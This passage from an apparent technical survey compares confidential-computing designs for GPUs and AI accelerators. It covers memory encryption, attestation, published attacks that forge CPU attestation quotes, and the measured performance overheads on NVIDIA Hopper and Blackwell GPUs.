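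| Scheme | What it exploits | Version numbers | Data covered by one MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | no particular pattern | one per 64 bytes, in external memory with a tree | 64 bytes |
| TNPU | networks process data in tiles | one per tile, in a small table | 64 bytes |
| MGX | the accelerator knows its own schedule | calculated on the chip | one object, such as a run of results |
| GuardNN | each layer's results are written evenly | from on-chip counters, with help from the host for reads | 512 bytes |
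| Common Counters | GPU programs often write whole segments evenly | one per 128 KB where possible, otherwise one per block with a tree | 128 bytes |
| PSSM, Plutus | GPU memory has small sectors | one shared number plus a few bits per sector, with a tree | 128 bytes |

TNPU, MGX and GuardNN reduce overhead the most because they are the least general, and their savings disappear on a chip that runs arbitrary programs. Common Counters is a sensible compromise for GPUs that run neural networks, since weights and inputs usually arrive in one large copy. PSSM and Plutus should perform better when a program writes to memory irregularly. None of the GPU schemes eliminates the MACs, which still add 6.25% storage overhead at 8 bytes per block.

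Securator, another neural-network design, also uses fewer MACs. It keeps one 32-byte MAC for each layer on the chip, so checking adds almost no memory traffic. However, the chip cannot finish checking a layer until it has read the whole layer.

All these schemes need new hardware, whereas LITE is mainly a software method for GPUs. It keeps data encrypted in the GPU's memory and caches, and the program's own code decrypts the data in registers just before using it. Some unencrypted data may still sit briefly in on-chip memory. LITE protects GDDR memory against probing, but decryption takes arithmetic units away from the program's main computation.

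### Moving data between two encrypted memories

A CPU with encrypted memory and an accelerator with its own encryption scheme cannot exchange encrypted blocks directly. The CPU may store a version number and a MAC for each 64 bytes, while the accelerator uses one version number for a megabyte. The sender has to decrypt the data and send it under a shared key, and the receiver has to encrypt it again in its own format.

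Wang and colleagues simulated this for language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters running on a neural processor. Before the first token, preparing and synchronising the security information added 48% to 73% to the computing time. While the models generated text, the exchange added 40% to 45%.

The second result looks high for an ordinary language-model service, because the weights stay in the accelerator's memory once loaded and each new token is only a few bytes. The simulation has the CPU and accelerator update and check security information throughout generation, and a design that avoided this could do much better. The overhead before the first token is harder to avoid, because the weights have to be loaded into the accelerator at least once.

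GuardNN incurs a similar overhead when it imports the weights, but only once per session. Its host has no encrypted memory whose format the accelerator must match, because the user encrypts the data before sending it. A design that combines a CPU enclave with encrypted accelerator memory would need either a common block size or an accelerator that can read the CPU's format directly.

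## What attestation proves, and which components the user must trust

Memory encryption and page-table checks do not help a user whose data never reaches the protected chip. A malicious host can run a program that imitates the accelerator and still returns correct results, either by computing them on the CPU or by copying the data and forwarding the work to a real accelerator. A hospital, for example, could receive accurate diagnoses while the host kept copies of the patients' scans.

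*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) analyses the forwarding attack for cloud services. A client can receive a valid identity and valid attestation evidence and still expose its data if the two belong to different endpoints. The evidence therefore has to be tied to the key that protects the user's data, since knowing that a genuine accelerator exists somewhere isn't enough.

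### Graviton: a key burned into the GPU

The manufacturer of a Graviton GPU burns a secret endorsement key into fuses on the chip and adds the matching public key to a repository. Each time the GPU boots, it generates a new pair of attestation keys. It stores the private key in the command processor and signs the public key with the endorsement key. The driver sends the signed key to a certificate authority, which checks the signature against the repository and issues a certificate. The driver can safely store this certificate, because any alteration would invalidate it.

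The user's runtime checks the GPU when it creates a secure context:

1. The runtime generates a key pair, and the public key goes to the GPU with CH_CREATE.
2. The command processor generates the channel encryption key and encrypts it with that public key.
3. The command processor puts the result in a quote, along with a hash of the runtime's public key, the channel number, the firmware version, and flags showing whether debugging and preemption are on. It signs the quote with the attestation key.
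4. The runtime checks the certificate, the signature and the hash, and then decrypts the channel encryption key.

A software imitation of the GPU has no certified key, so it cannot sign a quote. It could relay a quote from a real Graviton GPU, but only the runtime could decrypt the channel key inside, so the imitation could not read the commands it forwarded. If it replaced the runtime's public key with its own, the hash in the quote would not match. Replaying an old quote also fails, because the runtime makes a new key pair for each context.

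Graviton's attestation quote identifies the hardware but doesn't cover code loaded later, which the runtime checks with the CH_MEASURE command. Graviton authenticates the fingerprints this command produces with the channel encryption key, so only someone who has the key can verify them. A remote user whose runtime is in a cloud enclave therefore checks the enclave through SGX and relies on the enclave's program to check the GPU.

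### HIX: a GPU that cannot identify itself

The unmodified GPU in HIX has no identity key, so attestation evidence has to come from the CPU. SGX attestation shows the user that a genuine Intel processor is running the expected driver code in the GPU enclave. It also covers the PCIe routing registers.

The enclave must then confirm that it controls a real GPU. HIX relies on the root complex for this, because it reports only physically attached devices, which excludes software imitations. The enclave next reads the GPU's BIOS from the card and verifies it, then resets the GPU to remove any malicious program. The reset alone would not be enough, because a modified BIOS could remain afterwards.

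These checks defeat an imitation made only of software. However, the root complex can establish where a device is attached but not who made it. Someone could install an FPGA card that reports a GPU's identification numbers and returns a genuine BIOS copied from another GPU of the same model. The BIOS check would not expose this card. HIX excludes this attack by assuming that the GPU is genuine and safe from physical attack. That assumption is weaker if the machine already contains a programmable card that the host might be able to reconfigure remotely.

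The key exchange has the same weakness. Diffie–Hellman keeps the shared key secret from an eavesdropper but does not authenticate the parties. The user's enclave and the GPU enclave authenticate each other through attestation, but the GPU cannot sign its messages, so the GPU enclave has only the trusted path between them as evidence that it shares a key with the GPU.

If host software cannot use that path, the enclave could just as safely write a random key straight into the GPU. Diffie–Hellman adds protection against someone who taps the PCIe link without changing anything. It does not protect against an attacker who can also alter packets, whom Jang and colleagues exclude. Such an attacker could agree on one key with the enclave and another with the GPU, then read and re-encrypt everything between them.

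Gu and colleagues briefly describe SAGE, a later system that also works with unmodified GPUs. It uses an SGX enclave as a local verifier to establish trust in the GPU at run time.

### Telekine and GuardNN: no enclave in between

Telekine has no attestation of its own and relies on that of the GPU's TEE, which Hunt and colleagues model on Graviton. Unlike in Graviton, the user's own machine checks the evidence and agrees on the key with the GPU. The untrusted relay is well placed to imitate the GPU, but the imitation would fail for the same reasons as with Graviton.

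The GPU must also prove that the expected code is at the expected addresses with the expected permissions. Hunt and colleagues assume that every kernel the program will launch, and any initial data, is already on the GPU when attestation finishes. This suits a trained image classifier, but a program that compiles new kernels as it runs would need a further check, such as CH_MEASURE.

GuardNN authenticates the accelerator without a CPU enclave. An imitation accelerator can answer the first instruction, GetPK, by copying a real accelerator's public key and certificate, neither of which is secret. It fails at InitSession, where it must sign its part of the key exchange with the matching private key.

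The FPGA prototype could not offer this assurance, because Hua and colleagues had no secure way to attest the circuit loaded into it. A malicious host could therefore have loaded a genuine chip with an imitation of GuardNN that also leaked the scans.

A HETEE user attests the security controller, which reaches the GPUs through its own switch. Host software cannot insert a fake GPU behind that switch, so an attacker would have to open the box to do so.

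### The starting state and the computation

A measurement shows what was in memory when it was taken. If the multiplication kernel has a bug that lets a specially crafted matrix make it leak data, its measurement is the same whether or not it ever receives such a matrix. SGX's enclave measurement and CH_MEASURE both have this limit.

Graviton's user can still infer that the enclave started with the right program, that the GPU accepted only that program's commands, in order, and that the runtime had measured or securely copied every kernel. If the program and the kernels have no exploitable bugs, the result must be the one the user wanted. Telekine's user can reason the same way in fewer steps, because they sent all the commands from their own machine. Telekine is designed to give the user either an error or a result that a GPU under an honest provider could have produced.

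Verifying the starting state is not enough for GuardNN, because the untrusted host chooses the instructions after the session starts. When integrity protection is on, the accelerator therefore hashes the inputs and weights as they arrive, and each instruction and its operands as it runs. The SignOutput instruction signs these hashes together with a hash of the output.

The signature is of little use unless the hospital knows which instructions would have been correct. It can generate the list of instructions itself with the same software as the host, or ask the host for the list and check that it computes the network. A matching hash then proves that the accelerator ran exactly that list. This work is manageable for an image classifier because every scan of the same size can use the same list, but a language model's list would grow with each token it generated.

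*WarpGuard* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence of what programmable GPUs compute. It traces the execution path of each kernel by warp, a group of threads that the GPU schedules together, and links each launch to the place in the CPU program that requested it. This reveals kernels that an attacker diverted while they ran, and some attacks that exploit the interaction between CPU and GPU. The prototype runs entirely in software with a moderate slowdown and is meant for security-critical embedded devices. The trace doesn't include all the data, so a kernel could process the wrong matrix and still follow the expected path.

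### The trusted components side by side

The table lists what must work correctly for each design's protection to hold. In every design, the user must also trust the manufacturers of the trusted chips. The last row covers NVIDIA's confidential mode, which requires a confidential VM on the host.

| Design | Trusted hardware | Trusted software | Relies on a TEE in the host CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | CPU package; GPU package, including its memory | User's program and GPU runtime; GPU firmware | Yes, unless the program runs on the user's premises |
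| HIX | CPU package; PCIe root complex and path to the GPU; whole GPU card | User's program and library; critical driver functions; GPU BIOS | Yes |
| Telekine | User's own machine; GPU package, including its memory | User's program and GPU libraries; GPU firmware | No |
| GuardNN | Accelerator chip | Firmware on the chip | No |
| HETEE | Controller, switch, microserver and GPUs; tamper-resistant box | Controller's software; driver and AI software on the customer's microserver | No |
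| CRONUS | Arm CPU and its device controllers; devices the job uses | User's program; hypervisor and shared components; small operating system for each device used | Yes |
| Honeycomb | AMD CPU; whole GPU card | User's program; validator and two monitors; startup firmware if there is no secure I/O bus | Yes |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | CPU package; GPU package, including its memory | Everything in the confidential VM, including its operating system and GPU driver; GPU firmware | Yes |

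GuardNN has the shortest entry, and Hua and colleagues contrast its 21,800 lines of code with the "millions" they give for a CPU TEE. Line counts are a poor way to compare these designs because GuardNN's figure includes the design of the accelerator itself, while the figures for Honeycomb and CRONUS exclude the CPU and the GPU, whose designs are far more complex and mostly secret.

The location of the trusted code also affects whom a bug endangers. A bug in HIX's driver enclave endangers every user of the GPU because they all share the enclave. In Graviton, a bug in one customer's runtime endangers only that customer. In NVIDIA's system, a customer's confidential VM contains a whole operating system and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the VM also defeats the GPU's protection, even if the GPU works perfectly.

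### When attackers have the CPU's keys

Five of the eight designs in the table normally rely on a TEE in the host CPU. A malicious host can attack them by imitating the CPU enclave or confidential VM instead of the accelerator, though this usually fails because the imitation cannot sign a valid quote. Three attacks published in 2025 undermined that protection by observing or interfering with the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap target the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail, reported a few weeks later, works with current DDR5 (The Hacker News, 2025).

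In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. The probe sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted data passing between them, but cannot decrypt it. However, Intel's servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data. Chuang and colleagues recognised these repeats while the processor signed a quote, and used them to recover a key that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on.

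The version numbers described in the previous section are meant to prevent such repeats. Chuang and colleagues call deterministic encryption a step back from SGX on Intel's earlier client processors, which could protect at most 512 MB of memory but varied the ciphertext between writes and protected against replay. Server processors can protect up to 1 TB, but without either safeguard. The HIX prototype ran on one of the earlier client processors, so this particular attack would probably not have worked on it.

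With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, mentions a forged TDX quote that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. A forger trying to deceive a user would instead copy the measurements of the program the user expects.

### What this means for the GPU

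If a server using Graviton has this weakness, the host can run an imitation of the user's enclave in ordinary memory and sign a quote for it with the stolen key. The hospital checks the quote, finds the right measurement and sends its scans, which the host can now read. The host can then also open a secure context on a genuine Graviton GPU, whose quote will be valid. Because the host holds the channel key, the GPU protects that context from everyone except the host.

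HIX is also vulnerable because its GPU supplies no signed evidence. Everything the user knows about the GPU comes from an enclave that the host can now imitate. Telekine and GuardNN avoid this attack because the user checks the accelerator directly. They would fail if somebody extracted the accelerator's own key, but the attacks on CPU memory do not extract it.

Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it belonged to theirs, so they did not need to steal the keys that NVIDIA's protected GPUs have. Two applications, a notebook host and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE.

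*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a current system in which the user receives two separate pieces of evidence, a TDX quote that covers the VM and an NVIDIA report that covers the GPU. According to Intel's documentation, its verification service collects the two independently, and the GPU may be on a remote server. Two genuine reports therefore do not prove that the VM and the GPU belong together. The user relies on the software in the VM to establish that, and on the CPU's quote to show that the software is genuine. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential VMs, accordingly calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor".

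*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a closer link between the TDX quote and the GPU's report. The VM puts the report inside the quote, so the CPU's signature covers both. This prevents a host from pairing one machine's quote with another machine's GPU report, unless the host has the CPU's key. A host with that key can forge a quote containing any GPU report, so nesting the reports does not stop the attack by Chuang and colleagues.

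Attestation would be stronger if it tied the GPU directly to the user. If the GPU's signed report contained a public key that the user had generated, as Graviton's quote contains its runtime's public key, an attacker could not redirect the session by forging a CPU quote. The user's own machine would then have to send commands to the GPU over the network, as in Telekine, which would add delay.

### Keys stolen by software, and possible defences

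Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted keys without physical access, using only software, on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. These processors derive a separate signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a secret seed. Older firmware receives a value that has been hashed more times. Since the hash can't be reversed, a break in old firmware should not reveal the keys of newer versions.

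Shen and Qin got around this by recovering the seed itself. They loaded outdated firmware with a known flaw, ran their own code on the chip's security processor, and exploited missing write protection on the fuses. An attacker with the seed can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw. The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite its stored firmware. Confidential VMs are supposed to withstand an attacker with that kind of control.

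If the hospital's software accepts every chip with a valid certificate, an attacker can succeed with one compromised processor anywhere, without breaking into the machine the hospital rents. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places, or requiring proof of location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) takes the second approach and ties a VM's attestation to evidence from a separate security chip in the data centre.

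Location checks make it harder for an outsider to pass off a machine at home as one in a well-guarded data centre. They do not protect against the data centre's own staff, who could install a probe at an approved location. Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of generative models on TDX and an H100, also excludes memory probes and physically swapped GPUs. These exclusions may be acceptable to a hospital that fears an intruder in the provider's software. If the hospital distrusts the provider itself, a valid quote from such a CPU is weak evidence, however well the GPU protects its own memory.

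## Whether the reported overheads can be compared

The headline overheads, meaning how much the protection slows users' work, are about 3% for GuardNN, 10–22% for Telekine, 17–33% for Graviton and 26% for HIX. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the designs because each compares two running times from one team's own setup, and the setups have very little in common.

| Design | Test hardware | Unprotected baseline | Workload | Emulated or assumed | What the overhead pays for |
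|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | NVIDIA GTX Titan Black | Same open-source GPU software, unmodified | Two small neural networks, option pricing | New GPU commands; a decryption engine for the 17% figure; no CPU enclave | Secrecy and integrity against host software and PCIe taps |
| HIX | NVIDIA GTX 580 | Unmodified Gdev | Nine short Rodinia programs | New CPU instructions and PCIe lockdown | Secrecy and integrity against host software |
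| Telekine | AMD Radeon RX Vega 64 | Program running beside the GPU | Training three image classifiers | The GPU's TEE; a 10-millisecond network delay | The same as Graviton, plus hidden timing |
| GuardNN | Xilinx FPGA | Unmodified CHaiDNN | Classifying pictures with four networks | Attestation of the FPGA's circuit | Secrecy against host software and memory taps, but not integrity |

The figures are also different kinds of statistics. HIX's figure is an average over nine programs, while Graviton's and Telekine's are ranges over three. GuardNN's figure is the highest of 32 measurements, which average 1.0%.

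An overhead in percent also depends on the speed of the accelerator. Yin and Wang (2026) report in *The Serialized Bridge* that confidential mode reduced the speed of the same software and workload by about 10% on NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 and by about 26% on the much faster B300. A faster GPU shortens the computation but not the delay in reaching the GPU, so that delay takes up a larger share of the total time. HIX and GuardNN both ran on slow hardware, which may have lowered their reported overheads.

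### A simple cost model

It is more useful to compare the operations that protection slows down. The extra time for a job is roughly

extra time = *B* × *b* + *N* × *n* + *M* / *W* + *R* × *d*

*B* is the number of bytes copied between host and accelerator, and *b* is the extra time per byte. *N* is the number of kernel launches, and *n* is the extra time per launch. *M* is the extra memory traffic for version numbers and MACs, and *W* is the memory's bandwidth. *R* is the number of times the program waits for a reply over the network, and *d* is the round-trip delay. One-off steps, such as creating a context, add further time.

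The headline overheads mostly measure different parts of this sum. Graviton's overhead comes from copies and launches, HIX's mainly from copies, and Telekine's largely from the network. GuardNN's falls under the memory term, but its prototype stored no version numbers or MACs, so *M* was zero. Hua and colleagues attribute the overhead to slow encryption engines, which in effect lower *W*.

The sum assumes that nothing overlaps, so it often overstates the overhead. If a program copies the next batch of data while the GPU works on the current one, slower copying adds no time until it takes longer than the computation. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025), a study of the H100, uses a similar model with correction factors for overlap.

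### Graviton's copies and launches

Volos and colleagues measured both quantities the model needs for Graviton. Copying 64 MB to the GPU took 11 milliseconds without protection and 177 with it, 16 times as long. Encrypting the data on the CPU took 25 milliseconds, computing its authentication tag there took 52, and decrypting it on the GPU took 88. They attribute the slowdown to missing instructions, since the CPU had none for the hash function they used and the GPU had none for AES. Small copies slowed down by a larger factor. Copying 4 KB took 0.46 milliseconds instead of 0.02, because the decryption kernel takes about 0.3 milliseconds even for very little data.

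For large copies, Graviton's extra time works out to about 2.6 milliseconds per megabyte, and HIX's matrix tests gave about 2 milliseconds per megabyte. The two designs therefore add similar amounts of time for copying, the only source of overhead they share, although HIX ran on an older GPU and overlapped encryption with copying.

A protected kernel launch took 9.2 microseconds, including 0.8 to encrypt the command and 3.0 to decrypt it. The rest may include the time an unprotected launch would take, so the calculation below includes only the 3.8 microseconds of cryptography.

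Suppose a program copies 64 MB to the GPU and then launches 10,000 kernels that run for 50 microseconds each. Without protection, the copy takes 11 milliseconds and the kernels take 500 milliseconds, for a total of 511 milliseconds. With Graviton, the copy takes 177 milliseconds and the kernels take 538 milliseconds (10,000 × 53.8 microseconds), for a total of 715 milliseconds, or 40% more. The table repeats the calculation with the same amount of GPU work divided into fewer or more kernels.

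| Work after the copy | Unprotected | With Graviton | Increase | Increase with a hardware decryption engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kernel of 500 ms | 511 ms | 677 ms | 32% | 32% |
| 10,000 kernels of 50 µs | 511 ms | 715 ms | 40% | 34% |
| 50,000 kernels of 10 µs | 511 ms | 867 ms | 70% | 41% |

The data, the computation and the protection are the same in every row, yet the increase ranges from 32% to 70%. If the single kernel ran for 50 seconds instead of half a second, the increase would be 0.3%. The choice of workload can therefore produce almost any overhead, even when a benchmark's author doesn't intend to mislead.

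The last column assumes the engine that Volos and colleagues modelled, which would decrypt a launch command in about 0.03 microseconds instead of 3. The engine helps programs with many short kernels but doesn't speed up copies, because a GPU kernel decrypts the copied data.

The paper's Cifar-10 results allow a rough check of the model. Command authentication slowed training and testing by 35–41%. Reducing the cryptography from 3.8 to 0.83 microseconds per launch should lower this to 8–9%, and the paper estimated 5–7%. If authentication had added the full 9.2 microseconds and the engine had removed little of it, the reduction would have been much smaller, so 3.8 is probably the better figure.

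### The same costs on commercial GPUs

Four studies tested NVIDIA's confidential mode on real hardware. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran language models on the H100 and H200. Yang and colleagues trained image classifiers on an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* covers the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, and Yin and Wang used the B300, from the same generation. Yang and colleagues are at the University of Virginia, while the other three studies came from companies that work on confidential computing. The Virginia results agree with the companies' on the main point, that confidential mode slows communication but barely slows computation.

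| GPU | Job | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | batch size 1 | 6.9% |
| H100 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, 4-bit | batch size 1 | none |
| H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | batch size 1 | 8.8% |
| H100 | Training six image classifiers | batch size 64 | 24% on average |
| H100 | Training six image classifiers | batch size 1,024 | 7.3% on average |
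| B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 64 requests at once | 39% |
| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 to 32 requests at once | under 1% |
| 4 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 32 requests at once | about 3% |
| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| B300 | Gemma-4-31B | 128 requests at once | 14% |

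These figures are losses of throughput, while the early papers mostly report increases in running time, which make the same slowdown look larger. A 39% loss of throughput means the same work takes 64% longer. The low figure for GPT-OSS-120B also calls for caution, because requests arrived at a fixed rate that left the connection to the GPU idle most of the time.

In the Hopper results, protection added a fairly constant amount of time per token. On the H100, it added 0.56 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.69 milliseconds for the 14-billion one. The larger model takes nearly twice as long to generate each token, so its percentage overhead is lower. The 70-billion model fits this pattern less well, with no slowdown on the H100 but an extra 5.6 milliseconds per token on the H200. Protection also delayed the first token of an answer more than later ones. The time to the first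 token rose by up to 25.6%, though that increase was only from 42 to 52 milliseconds.

Batch size matters for a similar reason. A batch of 1,024 pictures needs about as many launches as a batch of 64, so training with the larger batch needs about a sixteenth as many launches per picture, while the number of bytes per picture stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that the larger batch reduced the increase in training time from 31% to 6.7%, as the model would predict if launches and other fixed overheads caused most of the slowdown.

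#### Computation and memory

Kernels on the H100 took 0.48% longer in confidential mode, and matrix multiplication on the B300 was 0.2% slower. These results support the decision in Graviton to leave the GPU's cores and memory controller unchanged.

The model's memory term is close to zero here because, according to both Yang and colleagues and Yin and Wang, NVIDIA controls access to the stacked memory but doesn't encrypt it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but the speeds fit unencrypted memory better. Results from these GPUs therefore can't show whether GuardNN's low overhead for memory encryption would hold on a large chip.

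Unified memory is an exception, because the kernel has to wait while each page crosses the encrypted connection. In tests by Yang and colleagues, protected kernels that used unified memory took 189 times as long on average as unprotected kernels that didn't use it. Without protection, kernels that used unified memory took only 5.3 times as long.

#### Copies

Copying is still slow, but hardware has removed the step that took the most time in Graviton. Graviton took 177 milliseconds to copy 64 MB, and 88 of those went to a separate kernel that decrypted the incoming data. NVIDIA's GPUs no longer need that kernel. The H100 received protected data at up to 3.03 GB per second, and the B200 at about 10 GB per second. At those speeds, the same copy would take about 22 milliseconds on the H100 and 7 on the B200.

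The CPU is now the main limit. On Yang and colleagues' machine, one core could encrypt 3.36 GB per second, only slightly more than the H100 received. On the B200, using more CPU threads did not help, because only about one core encrypts at a time for each GPU. Yin and Wang found that opening more GPU contexts raised the total speed.

Unprotected copies have become faster too, so the relative overhead of protection has fallen less than the absolute overhead. On the B300, protected copies ran at 11 GB per second and unprotected ones at 55, so protection made copying 5 times slower, compared with 16 times for Graviton. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also gives a protected speed of 3.5 GB per second for the B200, which would make copying 15 times slower, but its more detailed measurements show about 10 GB per second. The B300 results support the higher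 speed.

#### Launches

The overhead of launching a kernel has not fallen as far as Volos and colleagues hoped. On the B200, submitting a kernel through the encrypted command path took 15.7 microseconds, compared with 3.45 without protection. The extra 12 microseconds are about three times the time spent on cryptography in Graviton's prototype and nearly 15 times what they expected to remain with a hardware engine.

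Graviton's reported overheads are hard to compare with the H100's, partly because Graviton's measurements left out the CPU's TEE. Yang and colleagues found that kernel launches on the H100 took 1.42 times as long on average with a confidential VM as without one, mostly because the driver in the VM has to call on software outside it to reach the GPU.

On a B200, the example with 10,000 kernels of 50 microseconds would take about 627 milliseconds instead of 501, an increase of 25%. Launches would account for 120 of the extra 126 milliseconds, whereas in Graviton the copy accounted for most of the increase. But a program that queues its launches in advance could avoid nearly all of this launch delay, because the CPU can submit a kernel every 15.7 microseconds and each kernel runs for 50. With 50,000 kernels of 10 microseconds, the GPU would have to wait for the CPU, and the job would take at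 least 785 milliseconds.

Programs can also record a series of launches as a CUDA graph and submit them all at once. In a synthetic test of 181 kernels on the B200, protection made the work take 2.4 times as long when the kernels were launched separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they were submitted as a graph. A fixed overhead of 12 microseconds per launch would account for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that protection added to the separate launches.

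#### Small copies and lost overlap

The two Blackwell studies give different main causes for the slowdown of language models. On the B200, the serving program vLLM took an extra 2.28 milliseconds per step with eight requests at once, which matches about 185 launches at 12 microseconds each. On the B300 with 128 requests, Yin and Wang traced nearly all of the delay to small copies, counting 1,138 that took 1.39 milliseconds each instead of 0.03. Six such copies per step would add about 8 milliseconds, close to the measured 8.7.

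Yin and Wang rule out launches as a cause because launching kernels separately slowed their protected and unprotected runs equally. That contradicts the synthetic test on the B200. The difference in load may explain part of the disagreement about vLLM, since 2.28 milliseconds is half of a 4.5-millisecond step but about a tenth of the 21.5-millisecond steps on the B300. In any case, the model needs another term for the number of small copies, because copying 32 bytes from the B300 took 40 microseconds in confidential mode, and the time per byte accounts for almost none of that.

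Much of the delay comes from copies waiting for one another. vLLM normally sends the results of one step to the CPU while it prepares the next. In confidential mode, copies within one context run one after another, so trying to overlap them only adds delay. With Qwen3.6-27B and 128 requests, turning off the overlap raised the B300's speed in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second.

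The remaining overhead depends on the baseline. Without protection, the same GPU produced 4,153 tokens per second with overlap off and 4,522 with it on. Protection lowers throughput by 1% compared with the unprotected GPU with overlap off, but by 9% compared with the fastest unprotected setting. The 9% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to turn protection on, because without it they would leave overlap on.

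The "34x model-load slowdown" in Yin and Wang's abstract has a similar problem. It comes from loading GPT-OSS-120B in 287 seconds instead of 8.4. Both times are for a protected GPU, with different loading software, so the ratio measures the gain from better software rather than the overhead of protection.

On the B200, moving the copies to a separate thread largely restored the overlap and reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. The table's two B200 rows, with losses of 39% and under 1%, are weaker evidence for the benefit of this change, because the 39% is for a model with 8 billion parameters and the other figure is for one with 72 billion, which would probably have lost less anyway.

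#### Memory allocation and several GPUs

Volos and colleagues expected real hardware to remove much of the roughly tenfold slowdown in allocating and freeing memory. On the H100, allocation still took 5.7 times as long and freeing took 10.5 times as long, because Intel's TDX slows memory management in a confidential VM. Programs that keep reusing the same memory can avoid most of this slowdown.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds an overhead that the early prototypes could not measure. On B200s, it lowered link bandwidth by 11–18% and raised the delay of a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14.4% of its throughput when generating 256 tokens per answer, but only 1.1% when generating 2,048, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt.

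Training has no such long phase of light traffic. On eight B200s, training a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* summarises the training overhead as 10–13%, which leaves out the 8-bit result.

None of the commercial figures include the overhead of hiding timing. On a B200, Telekine's dummy launches and transfers would share the command path and copy channels that already limit the GPU's speed.

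## Which hardware has to change, and what manufacturers have built

NVIDIA was able to build its confidential mode because it could change its own GPUs and rely on the support for confidential VMs that Intel and AMD had already built into their CPUs. The research designs also require hardware changes, and most of them need a chip maker to make those changes.

| Design | Who has to act | What has to change |
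|---|---|---|
| Graviton | GPU maker | New commands and an ownership table in the command processor, address checks, a key in the chip |
| HIX | CPU maker | Two SGX instructions, checks on address translation, a lockdown in the PCIe root complex |
| Telekine | GPU maker | A TEE like Graviton's that also hides when kernels finish |
| GuardNN | Accelerator maker | Seven instructions, counters, an encryption engine, a key in the chip |
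| Ascend-CC | Accelerator maker | Firmware and driver, but no new hardware |
| HETEE | Data-centre operator | A controller, a PCIe switch and a tamper-resistant box |
| CRONUS | CPU maker, then the operator | Arm's S-EL2 extension and a protected path to PCIe devices, then new system software |
| Honeycomb | Operator | Two monitors, a code validator and a new driver |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | GPU maker | Closed GPU memory, encryption engines, a key in the chip |
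| PCIe standards IDE and TDISP | CPU maker and accelerator maker | Link encryption and device checks at both ends, and support in any PCIe switch between them |

Gu and colleagues call the fixed design of commercial GPUs one of the greatest obstacles for researchers, but note that manufacturers can change it. Even so, of the 34 designs in the survey by Wang and colleagues for accelerators separate from the CPU, 26 place control in the accelerator or in extra hardware beside it, 5 on the CPU's side, and 3 on both. On phones and other small devices, where the CPU and the accelerator usually share memory, 11 of 17 designs place control on the CPU's side.

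### From Graviton to the A100

Of all these designs, Graviton has the best-documented link to a commercial product. In a 2022 blog post, *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud*, Microsoft traces its plans for confidential GPUs to two papers by its own researchers, one of them *Graviton*. NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and Azure then worked together on a first version for NVIDIA's A100. In a later post, Microsoft describes the collaboration as three years long.

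The 2022 post lists five things that a confidential GPU needs. Three are similar to features of Graviton: memory that the host cannot reach, a key in the chip for signing evidence about the GPU's state, and software that checks this evidence and encrypts all traffic to the GPU. The fourth is encrypted links between GPUs, whereas Graviton covered only a single GPU. The fifth is support in operating systems and hypervisors for attaching a GPU to a CPU TEE with encrypted memory. Like Volos and colleagues, Microsoft wanted to avoid significant changes to the GPU's internal design.

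These posts document joint work and a common aim but don't specify which mechanisms, if any, NVIDIA took from Graviton. NVIDIA's GPUs already protected films by keeping decrypted video in a closed region of memory. Most engines that read from this region could not write anywhere else. NVIDIA's engineers started from this feature when they began to consider confidential computing.

The evidence that NVIDIA used the other designs is weaker still. Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024), a set of slides, lists HIX, a rack-scale TEE and the Graphcore design alongside Graviton before it covers requirements for NVIDIA's GPUs. This shows that people at Microsoft knew of these designs, but not that NVIDIA used them.

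### A protected job on the H100

The A100's mode kept data secret, but Microsoft expected protection against tampering only from the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the host needs an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV. For AMD they recommend the SEV-SNP version, which also protects the VM's memory against tampering.

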